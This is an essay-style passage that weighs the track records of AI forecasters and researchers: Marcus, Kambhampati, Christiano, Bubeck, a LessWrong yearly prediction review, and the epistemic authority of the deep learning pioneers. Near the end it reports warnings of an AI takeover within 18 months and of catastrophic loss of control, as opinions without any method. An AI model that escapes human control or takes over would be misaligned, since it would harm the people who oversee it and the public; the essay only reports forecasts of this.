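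LeCun's cake analogy did not say when its prediction would come true. Steinhardt's forecasts of the 2023 MATH and MMLU scores are a clearer success for a machine learning researcher, because he gave both dates and probabilities.

### Two critics of language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on material like their training data and break down outside it. He repeated the argument in June 2025 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, about Apple's Tower of Hanoi study. In the study, Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, less than 80% of the time, and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Marcus concluded that language models are not a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good. Two readers replied that chatbots had solved the puzzle for them with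 eight and nine discs. One said the model had also supplied code, so it may not have worked out every move in text.

Marcus's general argument has held up well. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. But the argument is hard to turn into a forecast, because nobody can say beforehand which tasks fall outside the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was hard to test for a similar reason, since its title didn't specify which abilities would stop improving. Three months later, Minerva scored far higher on MATH than earlier models had. Marcus could answer that he had meant reliability and understanding, and a higher score doesn't disprove that claim.

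His predictions with deadlines are easier to judge. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. One is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year, marked this correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of them. A commenter objected that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task as well, which would bring the total to two, still within Marcus's limit of four.

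He succeeded here because most of the tasks demand reliability or exceptional quality, and he bet that these would come later than impressive demonstrations. He was also asked to look only one year ahead.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University studies planning, or finding a series of actions that leads to a goal. In 2024 he and his colleagues published *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A typical test was Blocksworld, in which a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The best ordinary language model they tried solved about 63% of the problems. When they replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, leaving the logic unchanged, no model solved more than about 5%. This suggested that the models were relying on familiar wording.

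That September the team tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and about 24% of longer problems that required plans of at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program quickly solves all of these.

Anyone who took the title as a forecast about AI products would have been wrong within months. Kambhampati can still defend the claim as one about models that answer without first reasoning at length, which he treats as a different kind of system from o1. Theorists' results about a single forward pass likewise still hold within their scope but would have misled anyone who used them to forecast products. Unlike most people whose claims are challenged, Kambhampati ran the test himself and published the result. By 2025 he had moved to a narrower criticism, telling Marcus that reasoning models don't reliably learn any single algorithm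 but that this is "not a complete deal killer on their use".

### Three theorists

Scott Aaronson, who works on quantum computing and complexity at the University of Texas at Austin, has been unusually open about what he failed to foresee. He used to think little of Ray Kurzweil's argument that human-level AI would arrive at about the time computers matched the brain's processing power. Kurzweil extrapolated a trend without explaining how anyone would write the program. Aaronson has since acknowledged that this crude argument did far better than he expected. He never published a dated forecast of his own, so his admission can't be scored as a failed prediction. His case suggests that theorists may be especially prone to the mistake of ignoring a trend until somebody can explain it.

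In early 2022, Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had trained as a theoretical computer scientist before helping to develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and known mainly for his warnings about AI, gave at least a 16% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

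Christiano underestimated AI, but the AI experts in that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave almost the same probability as he did, and the superforecasters gave a lower one. Yudkowsky gave the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should only about double the odds that his view of AI was the better one.

Among theorists, Sébastien Bubeck has had the clearest early success. At a Simons Institute debate in Berkeley in December 2024, he argued that scaling up existing methods would be enough to produce the new proof techniques that major open conjectures require. If specialists confirm the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs announced less than two years later, he was right about something the median researcher surveyed in 2023 thought was decades away.

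There are reasons to discount this. Bubeck had joined OpenAI by then, so he had an interest in the claim and probably knew of unpublished results. He set no deadline, and people can dispute whether the 2026 models are only scaled-up versions of the 2024 ones. He based his argument on how quickly models were improving, not on his theorems.

### Most predictions about 2025 were too high

The yearly review on LessWrong is the closest thing to a systematic record of such public claims. For 2025, jessicata graded 11 predictions made between 2023 and 2025. Marcus's was correct, one about training methods was partly correct, and nine were wrong or probably wrong, one of them narrowly. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. For example, Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and an anonymous poster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark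 on which the best model had reached 37.2%. In the ninth, jessicata underestimated AI, doubting that models could handle certain word puzzles.

This seems to contradict the surveys and tournaments, in which AI specialists mostly expected too little progress. Part of the explanation is that the predictions came from different people. Jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. AI Impacts sent its surveys to thousands of researchers, most of whom would never have announced a date in public. Marcus is the only prominent academic among those graded for 2025, so the review is little evidence about academics in particular. One commenter proposed collecting every checkable prediction by about 100 influential people and scoring them automatically, which would show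 what share of them came true.

Several of the failed predictions also differed in being about effects on the world, such as AI replacing half of all white-collar jobs within six months. These forecasters assumed, as Hinton did about radiologists, that employers would quickly use whatever a model could do.

Marking predictions right or wrong at a deadline also doesn't show how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The review correctly marks this as false. But if the recent proofs hold up, he was off by less than a year, while the median researcher in 2023, whose forecast isn't on anybody's list of failures, was off by more than two decades.

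Some of the predictions that jessicata collected for later years can now be checked. Julian Schrittwieser, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend to predict that models would be able to work autonomously for eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already longer than eight hours, so he was right if working for a day means succeeding about half the time at tasks that take a person a day.

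### How much authority do the pioneers have?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, written after Hinton began to warn publicly about AI in 2023, discusses how much weight the three researchers' opinions about AI's future deserve.

In their favour, each has worked on neural networks for decades and was right about the approach when most of their profession was wrong. They started when most AI researchers were trying to write down rules of reasoning, and they persisted from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when neural networks produced few successes.

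The three pioneers, however, don't build today's leading models. The essay counts only one big paper by any of them in the previous five years, so it ranks their knowledge of the details of current systems below that of the people who train those systems. It also suggests that they were right to choose neural networks, but for the wrong reason. They chose them because the brain is made of neurons, but backpropagation, which made the networks work, bears little resemblance to how brains learn. A commenter objected that imitating the brain was sensible, given how capable brains are. Like nearly everyone else, the pioneers also failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the years before the essay.

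The essay concludes that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but less than a leading expert would in a field with better forecasts, such as climate science. That seems about right, though it may still give them too much credit for betting on their approach. Many researchers of the same generation devoted their careers to other approaches with equal conviction. We call these three researchers pioneers because their approach won, so some of their apparent foresight may be luck.

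Researchers' shared success also can't settle disputes among them. In October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun argued in public about whether AI could threaten human survival; Hinton and Bengio were very worried, while LeCun was dismissive (VentureBeat, *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*). A year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both disagreed with Marcus and others who said deep learning had hit a wall.

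Prominent researchers remain divided. Bengio says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that he and others had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that "it might be just in a few years". According to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*, LeCun told the Financial Times that language models can't plan hierarchically or reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". That view is close to Marcus's, though the two quarrelled in 2019. Marcus writes in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun dismissed GPT-2's mistakes at the time as failures at mathematics, while Marcus blamed its lack of a reliable model of the world.

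Bengio's and LeCun's prizes don't help a reader decide which of them to believe. It would be more useful to ask what each expects AI agents to fail at next year. LeCun's claim about planning could be tested once he says which tasks would count.

Hinton's most quoted number is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, which he has called "not an unreasonable estimate", adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right that the 10% didn't come from an experiment, but neither did his own near-certainty that AI won't wipe out humanity by 2030. Nobody will ever be able to score the 10% properly, because if humanity survives the decade, that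 is the outcome Hinton thought more likely.

Some of the alarm among eminent researchers is also second-hand. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), Hinton said on 11 November 2026 that he was terrified because Christiano had been saying in lectures that an AI takeover could happen within 18 months. Hinton said he would pass this on to a group of government leaders. By Goldman's reasoning, an official who hears the warning from both men has heard little more than one opinion. In September, Christiano himself put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

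Hinton recently told The Guardian that AI would cause a "Chernobyl"-type event by the end of 2027, such as an attack that causes a massive power failure or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. He gave no probability, but people will be able to check the prediction after that date.
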